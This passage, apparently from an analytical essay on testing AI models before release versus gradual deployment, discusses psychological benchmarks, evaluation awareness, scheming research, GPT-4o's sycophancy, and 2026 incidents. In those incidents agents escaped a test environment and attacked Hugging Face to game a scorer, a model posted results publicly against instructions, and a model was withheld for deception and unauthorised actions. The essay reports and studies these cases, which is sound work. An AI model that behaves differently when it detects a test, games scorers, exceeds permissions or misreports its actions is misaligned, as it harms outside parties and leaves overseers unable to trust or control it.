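This is the best evidence here that test results can predict something beyond the test. But it comes from single questions with answers a computer can mark, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that few of them required a model to interact with anything or adapt as it went. It is an open question whether the scales would predict how an agent behaves after two days of unsupervised work.

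### Centaur and the missing instructions

A model can also predict results very well for reasons that would not hold in new conditions. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) further trained a large language model on human choices from psychological experiments, written out as text. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted people's choices in 160 experiments, and they presented it as a model of human cognition in general. *Nature* published the work in July 2025.

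The two-step task, one of the experiments, shows why accurate prediction seemed so significant. A player chooses between two options. Each usually leads to its own second stage but occasionally to the other's. At the second stage, the player chooses again and may win a reward. If the first option leads, unusually, to the second option's stage and the player wins there, a player who just repeats whatever paid off will pick the first option again, while one who keeps the structure of the task in mind will switch, because the second option is the more reliable way back to the winning stage. People differ in how far they follow each strategy.

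When Centaur played by itself, its choices showed a similar range of strategies. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts that this reproduces the structure of people's imperfect play, but argues that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for judging a first choice by where it is likely to lead. The paper also reports an average error of 0.51 when Centaur predicted people's choices on the task. This is the logarithmic measure of error used in training, so the typical probability Centaur assigned to a person's actual choice was e^(−0.51), or about 0.60, compared with 0.50 for guessing between two options. Part of the remaining error may come from randomness in people's choices, which no model could predict.

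Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, asked whether Centaur understood the tasks or relied on superficial statistical cues. When they removed or replaced the instructions, Centaur still did well on some of the tasks. This control, like Pfungst's with Hans, takes away the information a subject would need to succeed in the intended way.

A model could predict people's choices without using the instructions they were given. If people in a game repeat their previous choice 80% of the time, a program that always predicts a repeat will be right 80% of the time, even with no information about the rules or that the choices come from a game. If the experimenter then tells people to press the left button on every turn, they will do so, but a program trained on earlier players' choices may continue to predict the old pattern.

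A defender of Centaur could fairly reply that a good predictor should use a person's earlier choices as evidence when the aim is to predict the next choice in a familiar experiment. That defence does not help a researcher who wants to use Centaur to try out a new experiment before recruiting anyone, because the instructions will have changed. Success on some tasks without instructions does not show that Centaur ignores them in all 160. The result mainly shows that we cannot tell from a high score on the original experiments which of them Centaur understood.

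*Not Even Wrong* (2025) also objects that Centaur and the human participants did not do the same experiments. In a go/no-go task, people must respond quickly to one signal and hold back on another. Centaur's training data include about 150,000 trials of this task from 463 people, but Centaur reads a written version without the original images or timing. The paper suggests giving people the written version as well. If people behaved differently on the written version, Centaur would be matching human behaviour in a situation Centaur had never been in.

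### Similar effects with different errors

In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of behaviour. They adapted 13 standard psychological tests to text, gave them to 54 models with public weights and compared the results with published human data. Psychologists often look for an effect, such as people doing worse when distracted, and a model that shows the same effect can seem to work the same way people do.

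In the n-back task, a participant sees a series of letters and must say whether each one matches the letter two places earlier, as the last letter does in G, V, G. Some letters are lures, which match a letter at the wrong distance. Like people, the models reported more false matches for lures than for ordinary letters. But they also reported a match for 33% of the ordinary letters, compared with 7% for people. The earlier letters stayed visible to the models, so forgetting does not explain the mistakes. Recording only the lure effect would have made the result look human-like.

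The Stroop task, which involves naming a colour while ignoring a word for a different colour, gave a similar result. The conflict lowered people's accuracy from 98% to 93% and the models' from 93% to 56%. The models often answered with the word they were supposed to ignore. The difference was much smaller in the nine largest models, with at least 27 billion weights. Those models still reported too many matches on the n-back task, and across the 13 tests larger models were not consistently closer to people.

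The results on confidence matter more to anyone using a model, because a user who checked only the answers it seemed unsure of would miss many of its mistakes. On a set of general-knowledge questions, the models were right 66% of the time with an average confidence of 86%, while people were right 72% of the time with an average confidence of 79%. The models' confidence was also a poorer guide to which answers were correct. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher confidence about 57% of the time for models and 71% for people, with ties counted as half.

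The probabilities that the models assigned to possible answers were a better guide to whether they were right than their stated confidence. The researchers could compare the probabilities of the two possible answers in 41 models. This comparison separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.76, slightly better than people's stated confidence. Developers could therefore use these probabilities to give users a more reliable warning than the model's own words, at least for questions with two possible answers.

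In another test, models had to place a low or high bet on each answer. Of the 54 models, 37 always placed the same bet, including one that was right 87% of the time and always bet low. When the researchers relabelled the bets A and B and then swapped the labels, most of the models they retested kept choosing the same letter, so the test had largely measured a preference for a label rather than insight.

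Hou and colleagues also grouped the tests as psychologists do, under headings such as working memory and social reasoning, to see whether scores on some tests in a group helped predict scores on the others. Grouping the tests this way improved the predictions only slightly, and about 15% of random groupings did at least as well. This fits Kearns's warning, though a modest benefit would be hard to detect with 13 tests.

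The study has the same weakness that *Not Even Wrong* found in the work on Centaur, because no people took the text versions of its tests. In one memory test, the models recalled 13.5 of 16 words on the first attempt and people recalled 7.2, but the list was still in the models' input. All 54 models had public weights, and 51 answered without reasoning first. The three that reasoned were the only ones that distinguished matches from lures better than people did. The error rates may therefore be a poor guide to the leading commercial systems, but the reason for examining errors separately from effects applies to those systems too.

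### Models that recognise a test

People in experiments often try to guess what the experimenter is looking for, and some change their behaviour to match, which is partly why psychologists hide the purpose of a study. The counterpart in language models is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A fictional company with a conveniently placed password file may be enough to reveal that a scenario is a test.

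Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. To see what such a rise could do to a test, suppose that a model misbehaves in a share b of real situations, recognises a share r of tests, and always behaves well when it recognises one. The rate of misbehaviour that testers see is

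observed rate = (1 − r) × b

If b is 10%, testers measure 9.8% when the model recognises 2% of tests and 7.9% when it recognises 20.6%. If it recognised 90%, they would measure 1%. A developer who saw the rate fall from 9.8% to 1% might conclude that safety training had nearly solved the problem, although behaviour in use had not changed.

The formula assumes that a model is equally likely to recognise every test. The error would be larger if the model mostly recognised the tests in which it would otherwise misbehave, which may be the most contrived ones. Recognition could also have the opposite effect, if a model treated an obviously artificial scenario as a game and did things it would not do in real use. Counting the cases in which a model writes that it is being tested may miss some recognition, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

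Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, for instance by building them from real conversations. If they have access to the model's weights, they can also look for an internal pattern that correlates with being tested, suppress it and see whether the model behaves differently. As a control, they can suppress an unrelated pattern of the same size.

Much of the concern is about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues a goal that its developers did not intend. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, compares research on scheming with attempts several decades ago to teach sign language to apes. Some of the ape researchers relied on striking anecdotes and interpreted the animals' signs generously. Later critics concluded that the apes had often been copying or responding to their trainers. Summerfield and colleagues see similar habits in work on scheming,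 including a reliance on anecdotes, a shortage of control conditions, and language that attributes human intentions to a model. They want research on scheming to continue, but with more rigour.

The comparison with ape-language research is useful but has a limit. A few impressive signs could not establish that an ape had language, because language is a general ability. A safety researcher, however, may only want to know whether a model can ever do a particular dangerous thing, such as copying itself to another computer without permission, and one well-documented case is enough to show that it can. Researchers still need the controls that Summerfield and colleagues ask for to find out why the model did it and how often it would happen in use.

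### What people expect of a model

Behaviour in use also depends on which tasks people give to a model. Most users try a few questions and decide from the answers what else to trust it with, without ever reading a benchmark. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan studied these decisions in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). They collected about 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of how seeing one question answered changed people's expectations about other questions. People generalised in consistent ways, but the models' strengths did not always follow the same pattern. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones on the questions that people chose to give them.

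A better model can do worse in this way because its successes lead people to rely on it more. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth −10. A weak model makes obvious mistakes, so people give it only the easiest questions. It gets 95% of them right, for an average gain of 0.45. A stronger model impresses people, so they give it harder questions as well. It gets 90% right, for an average loss of 0.10, even though it would beat the weaker model on any fixed set of questions.

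GPT-4 tended to count 30 words correctly but fail on 29, which shows how people could misjudge a model's behaviour in use from its test results. Anyone who had watched it count several lists of 30 would have had good reason to trust it with 29, because a person who can count 30 words can also count 29.

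## What testing and use have each revealed

Both sides cite cases in which a model misbehaved, and many of the best documented involve OpenAI. A case supports gradual release if the company learned something from use that it could not have learned from testing, and the resulting harm was acceptable. It supports understanding models before release if a test found the fault, or could have found it, before the model did any harm.

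### GPT-3 and unexpected misuse

When OpenAI opened GPT-3 to developers in 2020, it had prepared mainly for political propaganda, but it also had to deal with spam for dubious medicines. OpenAI reported in 2022 that existing benchmarks often did not reflect the misuse it was seeing. Some were too narrow, measuring only bias about occupations, for example, while others grouped every kind of offence under "toxicity". Some used multiple-choice questions, although customers wanted the model to write text.

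In response to what it observed after release, OpenAI built its own measures of toxicity and classifiers to detect content such as harassment and hate speech. It then used them to improve the training text for later models. Supporters of gradual release can fairly cite this as a case where use led to new tests and changed how the company trained its models.

They can also cite what OpenAI learned about how often misuse occurs. The company had foreseen some of the misuse but expected it to be rarer. A tester can establish that a model will write an advertisement for a fake medicine, but not how many users will ask for one.

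OpenAI could have learned other lessons without customers. It says it first thought of GPT-3 as an internal research project, and so filtered toxic material out of the training text less aggressively than it might have. It could have inspected that text before giving anyone access to the model. It was also slow to act on some misuse because it had no clear policy covering it.

OpenAI wrote that deployment had taught it "far more than would have been possible through research alone". Nobody ran an equally long research programme without customers, so this claim has no point of comparison. OpenAI qualified it in a footnote, acknowledging that some models may benefit more than others from study before deployment. Some of the harm from deployment fell on the people who received the spam, and OpenAI did not estimate how many there were.

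### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's GPT-4o model, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update had done well in two kinds of test. In one, OpenAI ran the model on stored questions about mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. In the other, an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and habits with those of people using the old one. Those who tried the new version seemed to like it.

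OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to the model, and some of them said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no test for it in its release process. It had to choose between the scores and the testers' impressions. It released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault. One change in the update rewarded the model during training for answers that users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check. The company then judged the result partly by counting thumbs-ups, so a model that had learned to please people would do well.

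Averages can also hide rare harm. Suppose 10,000 people try a new version of a model, approval rises from 70% to 74%, and one person comes to believe something dangerous because the model keeps agreeing with them. The company sees 400 more satisfied users, and the person with the delusion may well be counted among the satisfied.

OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. After seeing how the model behaved in use, it changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. The sycophantic version was therefore in public use for about five days. In its first post on the subject, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and acknowledged that sycophantic conversations could cause distress.

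Wide use exposed the problem quickly, which supports gradual release. But the A/B test was itself a small release, and its results favoured releasing the model more widely. Releasing a model to a few people first gives little protection if the company measures only whether they like it. The staff who talked to the model did better than the A/B test, and a simple behavioural experiment might have done better still. Testers could have asked the same question twice, once neutrally and once after stating a wrong answer, and counted how often the model changed its answer. After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy.

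The warning may have been clearer than OpenAI suggested. The company wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. But The Decoder, summarising a *New York Times* investigation, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the new version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, and that managers approved it anyway because users came back more often. If that is right, the failure was in the decision to release the version, not in the testing.

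Earlier signs had also come from use. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that in March, Sam Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people having "incredible conversations" with ChatGPT. In April, OpenAI restored the March version, which according to The Decoder also had problems with sycophancy.

Users bore most of the harm, but its extent is hard to determine. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* reports that by June 2026 OpenAI faced at least 18 related lawsuits in California and one from the state of Florida. The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner’s delusions* covers a separate case, in which a woman alleges that the model encouraged a man who was harassing her. If she is right, the harm reached someone who had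 not chosen to use the model. These allegations are unproven and concern GPT-4o over many months, so they don't measure the damage from five days in April.

### The long-running model that OpenAI paused

In 2026 OpenAI let a limited number of its staff use a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model also got around restrictions that kept it from finishing a task, and that the company's existing evaluations had not caught this failure.

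In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only in the company's internal chat, but the task instructions said to submit them to a public website. The model submitted them publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the submission but could not reverse the consequences, which were trivial. Other people had already read it, and six later record-breaking entries in the same contest cited it.

OpenAI paused access and turned the failures it had observed into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions for longer and built a monitor that checks whole sequences of actions and can stop the work. When OpenAI replayed some of the old situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be minor. It then restored limited access.

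The length of the work matters here. Suppose that a model has a constant chance of a serious failure, at a rate of h per hour. The chance of at least one failure in T hours is

1 − e^(−hT)

If the chance of failure, h, is 0.001 in every hour, a one-hour test has a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. A single 100-hour test has about a 9.5% chance, and so do 100 separate one-hour tests taken together. But if the failure can occur only after the model has been working for 20 hours, the 100-hour test has about a 7.7% chance of revealing it, and the one-hour tests have none. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, which suggests that the second case is closer to the truth.

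OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". The first conclusion is persuasive. A company that withheld the model from all users until its tests were complete would have relied on tests that missed these failures.

However, the experience supports holding back public release at least as strongly. A small group of employees found the failures without the public's help, under monitoring and in a setting where the company could stop everything immediately. A public release would have exposed many more people to the same faults. The case supports a stage of limited use between testing and release, which someone who wants models to be understood first could also ask for.

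Better tests might also have found some of the failures. It was foreseeable that a model built to work for days would need tests that last for days. OpenAI says the public submission happened during an internal evaluation, so it is an odd example of something that only deployment could reveal.

The replay provides little evidence about new kinds of failure, because it used situations in which OpenAI already knew that the model had misbehaved. OpenAI added that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access, but it may have missed some. It published the post on 20 July 2026, the same day it found evidence that its agents had attacked Hugging Face a week earlier.

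### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack came out of a test in early July 2026, in which OpenAI was measuring how well two models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that the company did not intend to release. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had disabled some safeguards because testers learn little about a model's ability to attack if it refuses to try. The agents escaped their isolated test environment and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

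METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible because of an oversight. Their written reasoning suggests that they attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could get it to accept answers they had not properly earned.

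OpenAI had already seen some of this behaviour. In May an internal team noticed an agent exchanging messages with other agents, and agents using the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that the staff on duty decided the test could continue. On 5 July OpenAI shut down a system that agents had compromised, and two days later it resumed the tests. The leaders in charge of incident response did not realise at the time how much the agents were communicating. The company concedes that some early signals could have prompted it to act sooner.

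Training may have contributed too. According to Axios, OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded models for reaching an answer in unintended ways, including a case where an agent copied the answer. Someone who had closely examined what training rewarded would have had reason to expect cheating, though perhaps not on this scale.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, adds that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. Three days later, OpenAI found that its agents were the attackers.

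Hugging Face suffered much of the harm, though it had never agreed to take part in the test. The agents also got into user accounts on other services and into some of OpenAI's own systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for the details of the attack and $100 million worth of computing power to build defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

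This happened during testing, but it did the sort of damage that people fear from deployment. A rule requiring understanding before release would not have prevented it. The rule would have had to apply before OpenAI ran the agents at all, and researchers can learn very little about how agents behave without running them.

The incident also gives supporters of gradual release little reassurance. OpenAI says that the safeguards in its products would have recognised the attack as unsafe, which may be true, but this is the company's own judgement, made afterwards. The incident does suggest that a gradual approach would be useful inside the laboratory. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. OpenAI could have started with ten, checked what they did and moved on to a hundred. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll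 out*, Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's in London, says that the size of a group can change how its agents behave.

OpenAI appears to have learned something from the attack. On 20 September an agent in a training run again reached the outside world while it was supposed to be offline. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitor alerted the company within 15 minutes, compared with a week in July. Stopping the run still took about two and a half hours.

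### The release that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but said on 28 September that it would not. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes gave a false account of what it had done. It also went beyond what it had permission to do without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

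Mint reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had also improved by becoming less likely to give up when a task became difficult. OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. The earlier long-running model had posed the same problem, so what staff learned from using it may have helped shape the tests that caught GPT-6.1 Astra. If so, both testing and use contributed to the finding.

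Otherwise, the case mostly supports those who want testing to come first. A test found a fault and OpenAI held the model back, so no customer had to discover the problem. But OpenAI lost a product launch, and customers who would have found the model useful went without it.

The test detected the fault but did not necessarily reveal its cause. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford told the Science Media Centre that he welcomed the decision, but warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem does not necessarily remove the cause. He wanted evidence that any improvement held beyond those tests, and independent oversight of such decisions. Baronchelli agreed with withholding the model, but noted that the information released did not show how likely it was to do harm.

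Their concerns became more pressing on 17 November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, 50 days after cancelling its predecessor. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) says that Astra reached the "critical" level of cybersecurity risk and was OpenAI's first public model to rate "high" for the ability to speed up AI development. In response, OpenAI extended its monitoring and tightened its filters.

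Seven weeks is enough time either to correct a fault or to train a model to pass a particular set of tests. Outsiders could tell which had happened only by trying the new model on tests that OpenAI had not used in training.

### What the record leaves out

These cases are not a representative sample of what has gone wrong, because companies decide what to publish about their own models. A company that has reported no problems may have avoided them through care or luck, or may have kept them private. In 2022 OpenAI said it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents, but its account of GPT-3 contained only examples. The company and the newspaper disagreed about what testers of the sycophantic update had said, and outsiders learned of this only because employees were willing to talk to reporters.

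OpenAI might eventually have disclosed the attack on Hugging Face anyway, but Hugging Face had already made it public. Axios notes that Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their own models had also broken into real systems during testing. It is hard to know whether either would have said so if Hugging Face had not noticed the attack.

Outside investigators improve the record, but only within limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI examining the attack and received about 1,300 full transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, and those dates excluded the warning signs in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report.

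METR says that OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR also admits to a conflict of interest. Its investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in again, and they write that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Forlini found that OpenAI's own report also omitted the instructions its researchers had given the agents.

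Even a company that published everything could not report the harm it had prevented. Suppose a company tests 20 models, shelves the four that fail and releases the other 16, two of which do serious harm. The test caught four of six dangerous models if all the shelved ones would also have done serious harm, but none of two if they would all have been safe. The public record is the same in both cases, so readers cannot tell from it how good the test was.

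Harm prevented during use is also hard to measure. OpenAI presumably prevented some spam when it banned people who were misusing GPT-3, but nobody can count the messages they would have sent. Because people notice failures but not the ones that were prevented, both testing and monitored use look less effective than they are.

METR has asked companies to log incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. A log would make the record of failures more complete, but it would not show what a shelved model would have done. To find out whether its test results for GPT-6.1 Astra were accurate, OpenAI would have to let a few people use the model under close supervision, as it did with the long-running model.

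## How much understanding should release require?

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved in tests, and could do so without knowing why the model had become more deceptive. A stricter rule might also require knowing the reason. Before releasing a model, a developer could be required either to explain how it produces the relevant behaviour, well enough to predict that behaviour in new conditions, or to have measured how reliable the model is in its intended use.

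Suppose a firm wants a model to answer customers' tax questions. It tests the model on 3,000 typical questions and finds no serious mistakes. If the true rate of serious mistakes were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing none would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the true rate is probably lower. The firm has learned this without looking inside the model. But the result holds only for questions like the ones it tested. If the tax law changes, or a customer words a question to trick the model, the firm has no measurement to rely on, though it might be able to predict what the model will do if it has a good explanation of how the model works.

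### What the comparison with medicines supports

Critics of iterative deployment often compare AI models with medicines. In a 2023 article in The Hill, *Don’t let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*, the philosopher Moti Mizrahi imagines a drug company that knows its product has safety problems and proposes to deal with them by releasing it gradually. He thinks nobody would take this seriously, because drug companies must make a case that a product is safe and effective before they can sell it for general use. He wants AI companies to bear the same burden of proof and to test their products on informed volunteers first.

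However, a drug can be approved because it did well in trials, even if its maker cannot explain how it works. Zittrain (2022), in *Intellectual Debt*, quotes the leaflet for modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, which lists its mechanism as unknown. He also notes that aspirin was discovered in 1897 but not explained until 1995. The comparison with drugs therefore supports the second standard, measured reliability, much better than the first.

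It also shows what good measurements require. A randomised trial has a comparison group, so researchers can tell the drug's effect from recovery that would have happened anyway. The trial must also measure the right outcome. A trial that asked patients only whether they enjoyed taking the pills would have the same fault as OpenAI's A/B test of the sycophantic GPT-4o.

Mizrahi calls gradual deployment "utterly empty as a safety measure", which is too harsh. Drug trials are gradual too. They start with a few people and move on to more. After the drug goes on sale, a fourth phase studies its effects in a larger population. But in drug trials, unlike most releases of AI models, the results determine whether the next stage goes ahead, and a regulator outside the company makes the final decision.

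The comparison with drugs has limits because a drug is a fixed substance for a particular condition, while a language model has no single intended use and its developer can change it overnight. The trial with novices in a biology laboratory took months and covered only one kind of use, and nobody could run a similar trial for every use of every model. A regulator could instead apply the rule to individual uses, letting a model draft letters straight away but requiring a trial before it recommends drug doses.

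Consent would also protect fewer people than it does in medicine. The volunteers in a drug trial bear most of the risk, whereas Hugging Face had no part in the test that led OpenAI's agents to attack it.

### Intellectual debt

Zittrain, a law and technology scholar, says people take on "intellectual debt" when they adopt answers before they have explanations. Like a financial loan, this debt can be worthwhile, and he says only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knew how it worked. But he gives three reasons to worry when the explanations aren't found later.

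Without an explanation of how a system works, it is hard to predict how it will handle unusual inputs. Students at MIT altered a photograph of a cat so slightly that people could see no difference, and Google's image recognition system classified it as guacamole. They also painted a model turtle so that the system classified it as a rifle from every angle, though people still saw a turtle. The system's high scores on ordinary photographs did not indicate that it would make these errors.

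Debts also accumulate where systems interact. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon were using simple pricing rules for the same book about flies. Each day one set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its price at 1.27059 times the first's. Together the rules multiplied the price by

0.9983 × 1.27059 ≈ 1.268

so it rose by almost 27% a day. At that rate a $50 book would pass $1.7 million after 44 days, and $1.7 million was roughly the lower of the two prices when a biologist noticed them. Either rule would have passed a test on its own. Drugs pose a similar problem, because ten drugs form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, even before anyone considers three at a time. Zittrain notes that in practice people discover harmful interactions after the drugs reach the market. This supports the view that some lessons come only from use, but it is also a reason to keep watching after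 release.

Zittrain's third worry is that nobody will find out why the systems work. Companies hold much of the data and may be satisfied with answers that work, while the academics who most want a theory of the systems lack access to them. Public funding that favours answers over theory could make this worse.

He proposes a "balance sheet", a record of where people rely on answers that nobody can explain. Companies would deposit hidden data sets and algorithms with academic institutions once public use reached a certain level, and researchers would study the riskiest first. A system that gives medical advice would rank well above a recipe for banana pizza. The record would help people decide which explanations to look for, though it would not explain anything by itself.

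Language models make this kind of debt easier to overlook. Zittrain was writing about systems that give answers without reasons. A chatbot will readily give a reason, but the reason may be false, as when Claude's explanation of how it added two numbers described the schoolbook method, which it had not used. A user who believes such an explanation may wrongly think they understand how the system reached its answer.

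A partial explanation is sometimes enough. For example, one would have been enough to find the fault in Epic's sepsis tool. For high-stakes uses, a regulator could reasonably ask a developer what information its model depends on, without asking for a complete account of the computation. Behavioural experiments can often identify that information, as Pfungst's did for Clever Hans.

### When a delay is worth its cost

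How much a developer should find out in advance depends partly on whether it could undo a mistake. The following model is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Studying a system before release is worthwhile if

p × q × (1 − r) × L > B × T

Here p is the chance that the system has a serious fault, q is now the chance that study finds the fault in time to prevent the harm, L is the loss the fault would otherwise cause, and r is the share of that loss that withdrawing the system would undo. B is the benefit people forgo in each month of delay, and T is the number of months. The left side is the loss that study prevents on average, and the right side is the benefit lost by waiting.

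Suppose p is 0.1, q is 0.5, L is 1,000, B is 10 and T is 3. Waiting then loses 30 units. If withdrawal would undo 90% of the loss, study prevents an average loss of 5 units, so the developer should release the system. If withdrawal would undo none of it, study prevents an average loss of 50, so the developer should wait. Releasing and waiting are equally good when withdrawal would undo 40% of the loss (r = 0.4). A fault in a chatbot's tone, which a company can correct within days, is closer to the first case, and a dangerous ability in a model with published weights is closer to the second.

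The quality of the study matters as much as whether the loss can be reversed. Even if the loss is permanent, three months of study must catch at least 30% of serious faults to be worth the wait. Nobody knows what share it would catch in real systems, since researchers have little evidence of how well tests predict behaviour in use.

Developers can also use the model to decide when to stop studying a system. Suppose that the loss is permanent and that every three months of study reveals half of the remaining faults. The first three months prevent 50 units of loss on average, the next three prevent 25, and each period costs 30. The developer should therefore release the system after three months of study, although half of the serious faults would still be undetected. If L were 10,000, the same reasoning would justify 15 months of study.

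The model's most important omission is what people learn from use. Suppose the developer releases the system to 1% of its users for three months while the rest wait. If harm is proportional to the number of users, a serious fault causes 10 units of loss in that time instead of 1,000, or 1 unit on average once the chance of a fault is included. If use reveals 80% of serious faults, the limited release prevents about 80 units of permanent loss, compared with 50 for laboratory study, while giving up about as much. What the company learns may also make its next system safer, a benefit not included in the formula.

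This works badly if one person could do most of the damage, because the 1% might include that person. The developer then has to choose its early users carefully. In 2025 OpenAI listed some options for systems whose risks outweigh their benefits. It could run them in restricted environments, offer them only to trusted users, or release what they produce and keep the systems private. For example, a company might publish a vaccine design without releasing the model that produced it.

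The model also assumes that study is harmless, although the attack on Hugging Face began in a test. It adds everyone's gains and losses together, so a release that helped millions of customers slightly and ruined a few people would count as justified.

### The burden of proof

Nobody knows p either. If it could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.2 and the loss is permanent, then by the formula, the average benefit of three months' study is between 5 and 100 units, compared with a downside of 30 units. The decision may then depend on whether the developer has to prove the system is safe or somebody else has to prove it is dangerous.

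*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) criticises a loose coalition of people who want strong evidence before governments act. Rishi Bommasani and 16 coauthors wrote in 2024 that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policies. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, gave a similar reason for vetoing the AI safety bill SB 1047. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that estimates of the probability of catastrophe from AGI are not meaningful, because there are no past cases to calibrate them against.

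That last argument is a good objection to a precise estimate of p, but it applies equally to the claim that p is small. Defenders of a high standard have a stronger argument when they point out that strict rules have drawbacks too, and that a ban has them whether or not the danger is real.

Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is biased towards finding no harm. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms, such as prejudice that appears only in a model's word associations, are also harder to study than others.

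A good record can also mislead if disasters are rare. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it was destroyed on the tenth in 1986. Even if every mission had a 10% chance of disaster, nine successes in a row would happen 39% of the time (0.9⁹), so they were weak evidence that the shuttle was safe.

Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence about AI with similar calls from the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which used them to delay regulation. They add that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had ties to for-profit companies that the article did not list. The article was later updated with a note that some authors had unlisted affiliations. This is a good reason to examine the argument closely, but it does not show that the argument is wrong, because people can misuse a demand for evidence even when the evidence really is weak.

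Casper and colleagues' most useful contribution is to separate two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, for instance by forbidding a release. Process regulation limits how they do it, for instance by making them register a model, assess its risks or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they argue that it strengthens the case for process rules, because the less anyone knows, the more valuable it is to make companies collect and share information. Better information would narrow the range for p in the formula.

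They propose 15 such measures and answer two objections. The first is that the paperwork would burden companies, and they reply that the largest developers have already promised to do much of the work. The second is a fear that reports would lead to stricter laws. They reply that this would happen only if policymakers found the reports persuasive, and that a democracy should not protect itself from information.

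Both replies are reasonable, although the line between the two kinds of rule is less clear than they suggest. A duty to publish a risk assessment before release is a process rule, but if independent assessors are scarce and each assessment takes three months, it has the same effect as a three-month ban.

The dispute has since narrowed. By July 2025, Bommasani and most of the original group were recommending that policymakers encourage testing before release, make large companies disclose more about their safety practices, and protect outside researchers from legal action. Both sides now want rules that produce evidence. They haven't settled what should happen if a developer follows all these rules and the evidence remains inconclusive.

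### What laws require

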